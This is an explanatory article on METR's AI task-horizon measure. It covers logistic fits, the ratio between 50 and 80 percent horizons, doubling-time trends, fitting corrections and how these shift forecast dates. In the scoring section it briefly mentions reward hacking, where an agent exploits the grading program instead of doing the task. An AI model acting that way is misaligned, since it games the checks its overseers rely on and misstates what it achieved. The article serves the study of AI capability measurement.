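# How success-rate thresholds shift dates read off AI task-horizon trends

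## What is a task horizon, and how is it read off a fitted curve?

A task horizon expresses an AI agent's ability in units of human working time. An AI agent here is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, edit files and work through many steps without a person prompting each one. Across a large set of tasks, such an agent will mostly succeed at those a skilled person finishes quickly and mostly fail at those that take a person all day. Its 50 percent horizon is the task length, between these extremes, at which its expected success rate is 50 percent. Its 80 percent horizon is the shorter length at which its expected success rate is 80 percent.

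METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reported that the 50 percent horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's chart of horizons against release dates became one of the most widely shared in the field, largely because its straight trend line is easy to extend. Someone who believes that a dangerous project would take a skilled human a month can extend the line until it reaches a month and read off a date. That date depends on both the curve fitted for each model, which gives its horizon, and the line then fitted through all the models' horizons.

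### The tasks, and the people who time them

The original suite held 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST supplied 97 varied software tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine-learning research problems, each eight hours long. METR wrote the other 66, which are single steps of a software developer's work lasting one to 30 seconds, to measure the weak models of 2019 and 2020. One of the shortest tasks is to pick the shell script out of four file names, which takes three seconds. A 56-minute task is to work out from examples how one data format maps onto another and write a program that does the conversion. An eight-hour task is to rewrite a tool that simulates stock trades so that it runs thirty times faster on a graphics processor. A computer grades every task.

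*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of current measurements, defines a task as a coherent unit of work that cannot trivially be split into independent pieces. Solving a thousand one-hour maths problems in a row therefore counts as doing a one-hour task a thousand times. A long task, in METR's sense, is something like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a fault that makes sense only in light of the earlier ones.

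METR bases task length on how long people, whom it calls baseliners, take to finish the task. They are professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average. METR gives them broadly the same instructions and tools as the agents and asks them to finish as fast as they can. The first paper drew on more than 800 of these attempts, totaling 2,529 hours of work. Where several people completed a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times by averaging the logarithms and converting back. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary mean is two and a half. According to an estimate in a January 2026 METR note on the method's limits, written by one of the paper's main authors, using ordinary means would lengthen the tasks by about 25 percent.

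Kwa and colleagues had measured human times for 148 of the 169 tasks they counted, and they estimated the other 21 themselves. Most of the tasks without measured times are long, and long tasks matter most for the newest models. When METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January 2026, it raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but only five of those 31 had measured human times.

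METR also leaves failed human attempts out of the average, on the ground that baseliners often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. This biases the task lengths downward, because someone who gives up after six hours would have needed more than six to finish. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with failed attempts included and found horizons 28 to 47 percent higher. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variation, so including failures affects the estimate of the current horizon more than the estimate of how fast it is growing.

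Task length is measured by the working time of baseliners who have no prior familiarity with the task. In a small experiment on changes to METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained that code, and that the agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. A "two-hour task" is therefore one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours, while someone who already knows the project might need twenty minutes.

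### Scoring the agents

Each agent attempts every task several times, about eight in the original study and six in METR's current procedure. Each run counts as a pass or a fail, and where a task gives a continuous score, METR sets the passing threshold at human level. For HCAST tasks, this is the target score that the human baseliners were trying to reach. For RE-Bench, it is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Reviewers then check suspicious runs for reward hacking, where the agent exploits the grading program instead of doing the task.

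Many tasks belong to families of similar tasks, and an agent that can do one can often do the rest. Before fitting the curve, METR therefore weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks carries four times the weight of a lone task instead of sixteen times.

Each agent's results form a scatter of points, each with a task length and a success rate. An agent fails some two-hour tasks every time but completes some six-hour tasks without trouble, and no length cleanly separates success from failure. Averaged over all models, though, success falls steadily as the logarithm of the time humans take rises (the regression has an R² of about 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect fit). This trend is the justification for using human time as a measure of difficulty.

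### Log-odds and the logistic curve

A straight line fitted to success rates would eventually pass above 100 percent or below zero, so the line is usually fitted to the log-odds of success instead. The odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, p/(1 − p), which is 1 at 50 percent, 4 at 80 percent and 9 at 90 percent. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, or 0, 1.39 and 2.20 at those success rates. Log-odds can take any value, positive or negative, so every point on the line corresponds to a probability between 0 and 100 percent.

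METR's model assumes that an agent's log-odds of success fall in a straight line as the logarithm of task length rises:

success probability = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the task length, and the regression fits h and β to each agent's passes and failures. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) converts log-odds to a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50 percent horizon. The slope β sets how fast the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of task length lowers the agent's log-odds of success by the same amount, whether from five minutes to ten or from five hours to ten.

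The curve's form comes from item response theory, the branch of psychometrics behind many standardised tests, which places people's ability and the difficulty of exam questions on one scale. Test designers normally infer a question's difficulty from who gets it right. METR instead bases a task's difficulty on how long it takes humans, so it can express the task horizon in minutes and hours.

A trap lies in the units of β. The formula says "log" without naming a base, and the value of β depends on the base. With natural logarithms, β is the loss of log-odds each time task length grows by a factor of e, about 2.72. With logarithms to base 2, it is the loss per doubling. Because log₂ x = ln x / ln 2, the two are related by

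β per natural-log unit = (β per doubling) / ln 2

and, going the other way, one multiplies by ln 2, or 0.693. The same curve therefore has a slope of 0.56 in one unit and 0.81 in the other, and a comparison between two sources that mix them will be out by a factor of 1.44. Slopes from here on are per doubling.

### Reading one model's curve

METR estimated that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a task horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent success and 25 minutes at 80 percent. tdo (2025) relayed both figures in *tdko's Shortform* on the day of the release.

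GPT-5's fitted curve plots its success rate against task length, on a scale where every doubling of length takes up the same width. GPT-5 almost always succeeds at tasks that take people seconds. The curve bends downward through tasks of several minutes, falls most steeply around two hours, and flattens out toward zero for tasks that take days. The task horizon for a chosen success rate is the task length at which the curve reaches that rate. For GPT-5, the horizon is 25 minutes at 80 percent and 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent.

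Since the curve has only two parameters, those two readings fix all of it. Between 25 and 137 minutes there are 2.45 doublings, over which the log-odds fall from 1.39 to 0, so GPT-5 loses about 0.56 per doubling. Simple arithmetic then gives its expected success at any other length:

| Task length | Log-odds | Success rate on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 2.13 | 89% |
| 25 minutes | 1.39 | 80% |
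| 1 hour | 0.67 | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 0 | 50% |
| 4 hours 34 minutes | −0.56 | 36% |
| 8 hours | −1.02 | 26% |

The slope is gentle. On this curve, GPT-5 fails about one in nine ten-minute tasks but completes a quarter of the tasks that take a person a full day. A steeper curve with the same midpoint would put the 50 and 80 percent horizons closer together. Both horizons come from the same fit, so the 80 percent horizon is not a separate measurement, and some analysts distrust it for that reason.

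A 50 percent success rate on two-hour tasks is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. METR found that on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results across repeated attempts only on the rest. Much of the uncertainty in the 50 percent figure is therefore about which task the model gets.

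### Human time is not running time

The January 2026 note describes an agent's horizon as the amount of serial human labour it can replace with a 50 percent success rate. The hours measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human. The most common misreading of the chart is that a two-hour horizon means an agent can work alone for two hours. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and look up fewer things. An agent with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in half an hour, or spend much longer on a task it cannot complete.

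The number also does not carry over to other kinds of work. METR applied the same method to other domains and found that horizons for mathematics were fairly close to those for software, but horizons for operating a computer visually were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models see badly. The note's estimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes. Even within software, task length does not always predict difficulty. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, although price should track an engineer's hours, and the note leaves this unexplained.

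The meaning of a task horizon becomes unclear for very long tasks. Most projects that take a person months involve other people, but no task in METR's suite requires an agent to go back and forth with a human. According to the note, the suite gives no way to tell whether an agent with a three-year horizon would match a person who gets a manager's feedback along the way or one who works without it.

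### From horizons to a trend line

For the second fit, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against the date the developer announced the model, then fits a line by ordinary least squares. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth, so the horizon doubles over a fixed period, called the doubling time. If the horizon doubles twice a year, the doubling time is about 183 days.

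Kwa and colleagues estimated that the task horizon doubles every 207 days. The endpoints alone give a rough check. GPT-2, from February 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. That is a 3,300-fold increase, or 11.7 doublings in a little over six years, about 190 days each. The fitted line gives a slightly longer doubling time because o3 lies above it.

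The researchers estimated the uncertainty in the doubling time by resampling the task families, tasks and runs 10,000 times and refitting everything each time, which gave a 95 percent interval of 166 to 240 days. The interval for any single model's horizon is much wider in relative terms, historically about a factor of two either way. But those errors are mostly shared across models, because a draw of unusually hard tasks lowers every model's horizon at once without changing the slope of the trend line. METR therefore trusts the slope more than the line's position. The same procedure on 80 percent horizons gave a doubling time of 204 days, which is almost the same pace, though the horizons are shorter.

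We can then find a date by counting doublings. A working month of 167 hours is 91 times o3's horizon of 110 minutes, or 6.5 doublings. At 207 days each, those doublings take 3.7 years, which gives a date at the end of 2028. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated from the fitted line, including its uncertainty, and gave a range of mid-2028 to mid-2031.

### The trend as of late 2026

The seven-month doubling time no longer describes the recent points well. METR recomputed the doubling time for three starting dates using its enlarged January 2026 suite, Time Horizon 1.1. The last column below converts the new doubling times into growth over a year.

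| Models released | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, enlarged suite | Growth of the horizon in a year (enlarged suite) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 17-fold |

The first row barely moved, partly because METR reused its old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of retesting them. In the other rows, the new tasks made the line steeper. They cut the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent, to 214 minutes, though the models themselves had not changed. METR's explanation is that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and it considers the new suite better but thinks it measures a slightly different quantity. For forecasting, the choice of starting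 year matters more than the choice of suite, because growth by a factor of 3.6 a year and by a factor of 17 a year give very different dates within two years.

The January values also predate a correction METR made on 3 March 2026, which changed its measurements. The correction fixed a mistake in METR's regularisation, a penalty term that keeps the fitted parameters from becoming extreme.

By then the suite was running out of hard tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that a curve needs failures as well as successes to show where it crosses 50 percent, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was solving some of the hardest problems METR had. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that its 50 percent horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in mid-January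 that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks Cotra conceded that this looked too conservative, but warned against taking the 12 hours literally. In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the page, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the existing tasks.

METR updated the evidence on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new suite includes more open-ended work and tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information in reporting that recent models, including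 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

These are rounded press figures, but they are consistent with METR's earlier tables. A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which falls between METR's January estimates for models released since 2023 and since 2024. The press accounts also say that the original chart showed a doubling every four months, but the 2025 paper's headline figure was seven months. Four months matches the later estimate for models released since 2023.

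Models did worse on open-ended work. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither result has an obvious place on a curve of pass rates against hours, but a long project would probably need both skills.

The working-week figure is presumably a 50 percent horizon, since that is METR's headline measure. Horizons at 80 percent are much shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a critical commentary from November 2026, puts Claude Mythos Preview at about four hours on METR's 80 percent chart.

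## How far apart are the 50 and 80 percent horizons?

The ratio between a model's 50 and 80 percent horizons depends only on the slope of its fitted curve, not on the model's overall ability.

### A formula for any success rate

Set the success probability in METR's model to p and take the log-odds of both sides:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = β(ln h − ln t)

Solving for t gives the task length at which the agent succeeds with probability p, which is its p horizon:

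p horizon = h × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/β)

The β in this formula is per natural-log unit. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) states the same result with 1/p − 1 in the bracket, which is the same quantity. At 50 percent the bracket equals 1 and the formula returns h. At 80 percent it equals 0.2/0.8, or one quarter, so the 80 percent horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). Dividing h by that gives the horizon ratio:

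horizon ratio = 4^(1/β)

The ratio between the two horizons does not depend on h, so a model with a one-minute horizon and a model with a one-week horizon have the same ratio if their slopes are equal.

An agent's log-odds of success are 0 at its 50 percent horizon and must rise to 1.39 to reach 80 percent. Each halving of the task length adds β to the log-odds, where β is now the slope per doubling, so the agent needs 1.39/β halvings. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, puts the average slope on the original suite at roughly 0.6. That makes 2.3 halvings, so the 50 percent horizon is about 5 times (2 to the power 2.3) as long as the 80 percent horizon.

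In the formula 4^(1/β), β is the slope per natural-log unit of task length, which is 0.87. Using 0.6, the slope per doubling, gives a ratio of 10, twice the right answer. METR does not label the unit of its 0.6, but the same post equates a slope of 0.25 with odds of failure that grow 1.28-fold per doubling of task length. Since e^0.25 is 1.28, its slopes are per doubling. The ratio of 5 also agrees with what Kwa and colleagues reported for the models in the first paper, whose 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50 percent horizons. Those limits correspond to slopes of 0.69 and 0.54 per doubling.

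The same arithmetic covers other slopes and other success rates:

| Slope per doubling | Doublings between the 50 and 80 percent horizons | 50 percent horizon ÷ 80 percent horizon | 50 percent horizon ÷ 90 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| 0.8 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| 0.6 | 2.3 | 5.0 | 13 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 6.8 | 21 |
| 0.4 | 3.5 | 11 | 45 |
| 0.25 | 5.5 | 47 | 440 |

The ratio is much more sensitive to the slope when the curve is shallow. Reducing the slope from 0.8 to 0.6 raises the ratio from 3.3 to 5, while reducing it from 0.6 to 0.4 more than doubles the ratio. A small error in the slope of a shallow curve therefore causes a large error in the ratio. The error is larger still in the 90 percent column, where the curve may not be meaningful. The curve is also symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so a model with a slope of 0.6 should complete 20 percent of tasks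 that are five times as long as its 50 percent horizon.

### Measured pairs

METR's chart gives both horizons for each model, but its written tables mostly give only the 50 percent figure, so the pairs below come from several sources. tdko relayed the pairs for Claude Opus 4, o3 and GPT-5 as METR announced them. The 50 percent figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's January 2026 comparison of its two task suites. For the 80 percent figures, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis of METR's results, cites the original paper for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of around 15 minutes, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported 27 minutes for Opus 4.5.

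Two of the 80 percent figures are less direct. Thomas Kwa of METR gave the 42 minutes for Opus 4.5 on the enlarged suite in a comment under the reanalysis, and he was not quite certain which model the figure belonged to. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR gives an 80 percent horizon of 1 hour 16 minutes after correcting for noisy task lengths. METR says the correction raised the horizon by 9 percent, so the uncorrected value is about 70 minutes.

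| Model | Suite | 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon | Horizon ratio | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Original | 56 min | about 15 min | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| o3 | Original | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Original | 1 h 20 min | 20 min | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5 | Original | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Original | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.7 | 3.4 |
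| Claude Opus 4.5 | Enlarged | 5 h 20 min | about 42 min | 7.6 | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Enlarged, after the March 2026 correction | 11 h 59 min | about 70 min | 10.3 | 3.4 |

The ratio of the 50 percent horizon to the 80 percent horizon has ranged from a little under 4 to a little over 10. A ratio of five is accurate enough for the models of early and mid 2025, but it is too low by a factor of two for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 in METR's fits.

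These ratios are also imprecise. METR's values for the same model change by a few minutes from one release to the next, which matters when the 80 percent horizon is only 20 minutes. GPT-5's 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1 to 4.5 hours at 50 percent success, a factor of 4.5, and from 8 to 65 minutes at 80 percent, a factor of about eight.

One commenter gave a longer list of ratios, covering 15 models, under *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a forum post that compares models' curves with those of METR's human baseliners. The ratios ranged from 3.49 for a version of GPT-3.5 to 10.64 for Claude Opus 4.5. Ten fell between 4 and 6, and the median was 5.36, for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The other high ratios were spread across companies, with 6.76 for OpenAI's o1, 7.14 for xAI's Grok 4 and 8.53 for a version of DeepSeek R1.

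The longer list gives only weak support for the idea, suggested by the table above, that the ratio climbs as models improve. Two versions of GPT-4 from 2023 already had ratios of 5.5 and 5.9, higher than o3's two years later. The post's author replied that a regression of the slopes on release dates shows them getting shallower, with a p-value of about 0.04 for OpenAI's instruction-tuned models. Across all companies, though, the trend did not reach significance until Claude Opus 4.5 was added. A trend that is significant only with its latest and most extreme point included is a poor basis for a forecast, and the author also called it noisy. Whether the ratio grows matters for dating because only a constant ratio translates into a fixed delay.

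### What a ratio of ten looks like

On the original suite, Claude Opus 4.5's 50 percent horizon was more than twice GPT-5's, but its 80 percent horizon was only two minutes longer. The two horizons give a slope of 0.41 for Opus 4.5 and 0.56 for GPT-5.

The two fitted curves cross at a task length of about 20 minutes, where both models succeed a little over 80 percent of the time. The curves predict that GPT-5 does better on shorter tasks and Opus 4.5 on longer ones. At eight hours, the predicted success rates are 43 percent for Opus 4.5 and 26 percent for GPT-5. Which model counts as more capable therefore depends on the chosen success rate. Comparing Opus 4.5 with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows this more clearly. METR put the 50 percent horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on the original suite at 173 minutes, almost two hours shorter than that of Opus 4.5. The commenter's ratio implies an 80 percent horizon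 of about 32 minutes, five minutes longer than that of Opus 4.5.

### How much of the spread is real

Some of the variation in the table comes from the measurement. The ratio for the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, fell from 10.7 to 7.6 when METR replaced the task suite. The ratio for Opus 4.6 also fell when METR left out the public tasks, which make up about 15 percent of the total. The model's 50 percent horizon dropped to 7 hours 11 minutes, and its 80 percent horizon dropped proportionally less, to roughly 51 minutes by the same back-calculation as before, so the ratio went from 10.3 to 8.4.

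The regularisation mistake that METR fixed in March 2026 also widened the gap. The penalty term made every curve slightly too shallow, which raised the 50 percent horizon and lowered the 80 percent horizon for strong models. Every row of the table except the last probably uses the old fit, so those ratios are likely somewhat too high. The mistake does not affect the last row, whose ratio is still above 10.

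METR then tested whether giving each model its own slope improves predictions. Its analyst fitted several curve shapes to each model's results with one family of tasks left out, predicted the results on that family, and repeated this for every family. A logistic curve with the same slope for all models predicted best. Fitting a separate slope to each model, as METR's published figures do, made predictions worse because it added more noise than information.

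Under the shared slope, Opus 4.6 has a 50 percent horizon of roughly 8 hours 20 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of a little over an hour and a half, both back-calculated from the noise-corrected values. The ratio is 5.2, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.58, close to the 0.6 METR found on the original suite eight months earlier. This is the best argument for "five times" as a general rule, and it suggests that much of the spread in the table is estimation error. It is not conclusive, because a test of average predictive error across 20 models could miss one or two whose slopes really differ. There are also reasons to think that the logistic curve is too shallow for nearly all models, which a shared slope would not fix.

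Claude Mythos Preview would be a useful further test, but its 50 percent horizon lies at or beyond the point where METR calls its measurements unreliable. If that horizon is at least 16 hours, and the commentary that puts the 80 percent horizon at about four hours from METR's chart is right, the ratio is at least about four, which rules out almost nothing.

### Slopes on other kinds of work

All the ratios so far come from software tasks. In a July 2025 comparison, METR estimated how steeply success falls with task length on nine existing benchmarks, without running new experiments. Where scores were available for individual tasks, or for easy, medium and hard tasks separately, METR fitted a horizon and a slope to each model. On multiple-choice benchmarks it added a term for lucky guesses, which raise scores on the hardest questions and make the curve look flatter than it is.

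The slopes differ considerably between fields. LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming problems, has slopes well above 0.6. METR suspects that its hard problems are harder in ways besides taking longer. A steeper slope means a smaller ratio between the 50 and 80 percent horizons. A model that solves half of all one-hour contest problems might solve 80 percent of those that take 20 minutes, while on METR's own suite the tasks would have to be as short as 12 minutes.

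Video-MME, which tests models with questions about videos, is at the other extreme. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7 percent of questions correctly on videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4 percent on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR extrapolated that its score would drop below 50 percent only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. On those raw scores, its 80 percent horizon would be two or three minutes and its 50 percent horizon more than 16 hours, a ratio in the hundreds, though neither number would be useful for planning. METR's explanation is that a question about a long video takes about as many steps to answer as a question about a short one. It checked this on another benchmark, CG-Bench, which records how much of each video is relevant to the question. Across 3,000 questions, GPT-4o-mini's success rate fell by less than one percentage point for each doubling of the relevant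 footage, a drop that METR could not distinguish from zero.

If more than half the models tested on a benchmark have slopes below 0.25, METR leaves the benchmark out of its main analysis, because it judges the link between human time and success too weak for a horizon to mean much. At a slope of exactly 0.25, the 50 percent horizon is 47 times the 80 percent horizon, so a model with a 50 percent horizon of one working day would have an 80 percent horizon of ten minutes. The cut-off is a matter of judgement, but a slope this low also makes both horizons unstable. When the curve is nearly flat, a few extra passes or failures can greatly change where it crosses a given success rate.

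The slope can also change within one benchmark as models get better. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, the time humans needed for a question predicted success well for GPT-4 Turbo but poorly for the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did about as well on questions that took humans longer as on quick ones. In July 2025, METR found no such flattening on its own suite, on LiveCodeBench or on practice papers for the AIME, an American mathematics competition, but that analysis predates the two Claude models with ratios around ten.

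For some benchmarks, METR had only an overall score and could not estimate both the slope and the horizon from one number, so it assumed a slope of 0.6 and solved for the horizon. In those results, the ratio of five between the 50 and 80 percent horizons follows from the assumed slope. The assumption can also distort the 50 percent horizon, because a slope of 0.6 converts each additional unit of log-odds into 1.7 doublings of horizon, while a slope of 1.0 converts it into one. When METR assumed a slope of 0.6 for LiveCodeBench, where it knew the true slope was steeper, its horizon estimate for OpenAI's o4-mini was far longer than the full data supported.

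The gap is most problematic for OSWorld, the only benchmark in the comparison that tests whether a model can operate a computer by looking at the screen. METR's data for it came from a public leaderboard. Models' 50 percent horizons on OSWorld were tens of times shorter than on software tasks, and nobody knows whether their 80 percent horizons are five or fifty times shorter still. METR put task-level results for OSWorld at the top of its list of next experiments.

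## Why do analysts disagree about the 80 percent horizon?

The discussion under *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a February 2026 reanalysis by the statistician Jonas Moss, includes three 80 percent horizons for one model, probably Claude Opus 4.5: 5, 42 and 110 minutes. All three came from METR's data. Analysts disagree partly about what "80 percent success" means when tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. The rest of the disagreement comes from the choice of fitted curve, which moves the 80 percent horizon more than it moves the 50 percent horizon.

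The 80 percent horizon depends on the fitted slope, so any error in the slope affects it too. Thomas Kwa, who wrote METR's January 2026 note on the method's limits, called the 80 percent figure "kind of an afterthought". The fitted curve has only two parameters and cannot fit its top and bottom separately, so a model that improves on tasks it rarely solves can get a lower 80 percent horizon. Kwa would prefer a spline, a flexible curve made of joined pieces. METR had not adopted one, partly because it had too few tasks to fit more than a couple of extra parameters and partly because reproducing its results already takes about 300,000 logistic fits.

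### How easy failures flatten the curve

Alexander Barry, a statistician who does some work with METR, examined these problems in its March 2026 note on modelling assumptions. His starting point was that models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial for them.

The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, and METR's fitting method, maximum likelihood, heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Suppose a curve predicts 99.9 percent success on a group of easy tasks and the model passes nine runs out of ten. The one failure adds 6.9 to the fitting error (minus the natural logarithm of 0.001). If the curve had predicted 90 percent, all ten runs together would add only 3.3. The fit therefore improves if the curve is lower for short tasks, and making the whole curve shallower lowers it there without spoiling the predictions for longer tasks. METR's suite has no tasks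 over 30 hours, so the data put few constraints on this flattening at the long end. Flattening the curve lengthens a strong model's 50 percent horizon and shortens its 80 percent horizon.

Barry tested the size of the effect on Claude Opus 4.6 by counting every task under 15 minutes as a success. Although this made the model's record strictly better, its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80 percent horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours, so the ratio between the two fell from about ten to a little over four. Only Opus 4.6 lost much of its 50 percent horizon in this test. Barry thinks this is because it was the model closest to the edge of the task suite.

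On its own fitted curve, Opus 4.6 should fail about one in 50 one-minute tasks. With the slope that Barry fitted to all models together, it should fail about one in 180. Telling those rates apart takes hundreds of runs on varied short tasks. The choice of slope determines whether the 50 percent horizon is ten times the 80 percent horizon, as on the model's own curve, or five times, as with the shared slope.

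Failures on long tasks can distort the curve too. In *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 forum post, the user shash42 pointed out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60 percent of tasks between one and two hours long but had a 50 percent horizon of only 59 minutes. It solved none of the tasks between two and four hours, but there were only six, mostly from cybersecurity contests. Those failures pulled the curve below the success rates METR observed on shorter tasks. A reader replied with an estimate that relied on tasks close to each length. The overall trend looked much the same, but the confidence intervals widened, because the logistic curve gets some of its precision from tasks much shorter or longer than the horizon.

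### The regularisation error

The regularisation mistake that METR fixed in March 2026 also flattened the curves, because the fitting procedure penalised steep slopes. It maximised ten times the log-likelihood minus the square of the slope, instead of the log-likelihood alone. METR raised the ten to 100,000, so the penalty remains in the code but has no practical effect.

The old penalty made 50 percent horizons too long for strong models and too short for weak ones, while 80 percent horizons generally came out too short for both. The penalty flattened each model's success curve, which turned the curve around a point in the middle of the data and moved its crossing with 50 percent away from that point. METR first estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 14 hours 30 minutes for 50 percent success and 63 minutes for 80 percent. After the correction, the estimates were 12 hours and about 70 minutes.

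Claude Opus 4.5 moved in the same direction. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces the values in METR's data file as of October 2026, its 80 percent horizon is now about 49 minutes and its 50 percent horizon about 4.9 hours. The ratio between them is 6, down from 7.6 on the same task suite before the correction and 10.7 on the original suite, so Opus 4.5 now looks much less unusual.

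### Other curves

Barry also replaced METR's curve with several others. One had much thicker tails, so that occasional failures on easy tasks would not count as nearly impossible. Another was a Weibull curve, which statisticians use to model survival times. Here the agent's failure takes the place of death. He also tried capping the logistic curve at 99.5 percent, because research on human reliability suggests that people fail even trivial tasks once in every 100 or 200 attempts. Finally, he tried methods that assume no particular formula, such as averaging the success rates of all tasks within a factor of two of a given length.

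For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50 percent horizon by up to 35 percent and raised the 80 percent horizon by up to 100 percent. For Opus 4.6, the most sensitive case, the estimates varied by a factor of about 1.5 at 50 percent and 2 at 80 percent.

The data help somewhat in choosing among the curves. Barry found that giving every model the same slope best predicted held-out tasks. He tried pulling each model's slope toward the average, and the predictions kept improving the harder he pulled, until all the slopes were the same. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, repeated the comparison and found the shared slope better on 11 of 12 scores. But several of Barry's other curves came close, including the Weibull curve and METR's own, so prediction error is weak evidence against any one of them.

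### Noise in the task lengths

Every curve so far treats METR's task lengths as exact, but they are very imprecise. Barry compared baseliners who completed the same task and found that 80 percent of individual times were within about a factor of three of the task's true length. When METR staff estimated a task's length before anyone was timed on it, 80 percent of the estimates were within a factor of four.

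Noise in METR's task-length estimates lowers the 80 percent horizon. Suppose METR lists a task at 20 minutes when it really takes people two hours. Agents' failures on it then count as failures on a short task, where the fitted curve predicts success. The opposite mistake matters less, because the model passes long tasks about half the time, so an unexpected success there changes the fit less. For the strongest models, noise also raises the 50 percent horizon, because the tasks that appear longest are disproportionately those whose length METR has overestimated.

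A simple check is to treat any task longer than eight hours as exactly eight hours long. This cut recent models' 50 percent horizons by 10 to 15 percent and affected the 80 percent horizons less. Barry's more ambitious correction is SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation). He could not remove the noise from the data, so he added more at several levels to see how it affected the results. At each level, he created 200 copies of the data with randomly altered task lengths, refitted the curve and recorded how the horizon changed. He then extended that relationship back to zero noise to estimate the horizon there.

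For Opus 4.6 the results were as follows. The uncorrected figures are worked back from the percentage changes that Barry gives.

| Curve | 80 percent horizon, uncorrected | 80 percent horizon, corrected | 50 percent horizon, uncorrected | 50 percent horizon, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's logistic | 70 min | 76 min | 12 h | 7 h 38 min |
| Logistic capped at 99.5 percent | 77 min | 85 min | 11 h 15 min | 7 h 4 min |
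| Logistic with shared slope | 96 min | 90 min | 8 h 20 min | 7 h 51 min |
| Weibull | 68 min | 74 min | 11 h 10 min | 6 h 49 min |
| Local regression | 67 min | 83 min | – | – |

The correction brings the curves closer together. Before it, the 50 percent horizons run from a little over 8 hours to 12, and afterwards they all lie between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes. The shared-slope curve barely moves, which is another point in its favour. (Local regression, which fits a separate short line around each task length, has no 50 percent figures because some of the noisy copies never fell below 50 percent success.)

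Barry warns against relying on these numbers. When he added about as much noise as the data already contain, the 50 percent horizon sometimes did not change and sometimes more than doubled. He could not rule out any correction to a leading model's 80 percent horizon between zero and a 50 percent increase.

### Typical and marginal success

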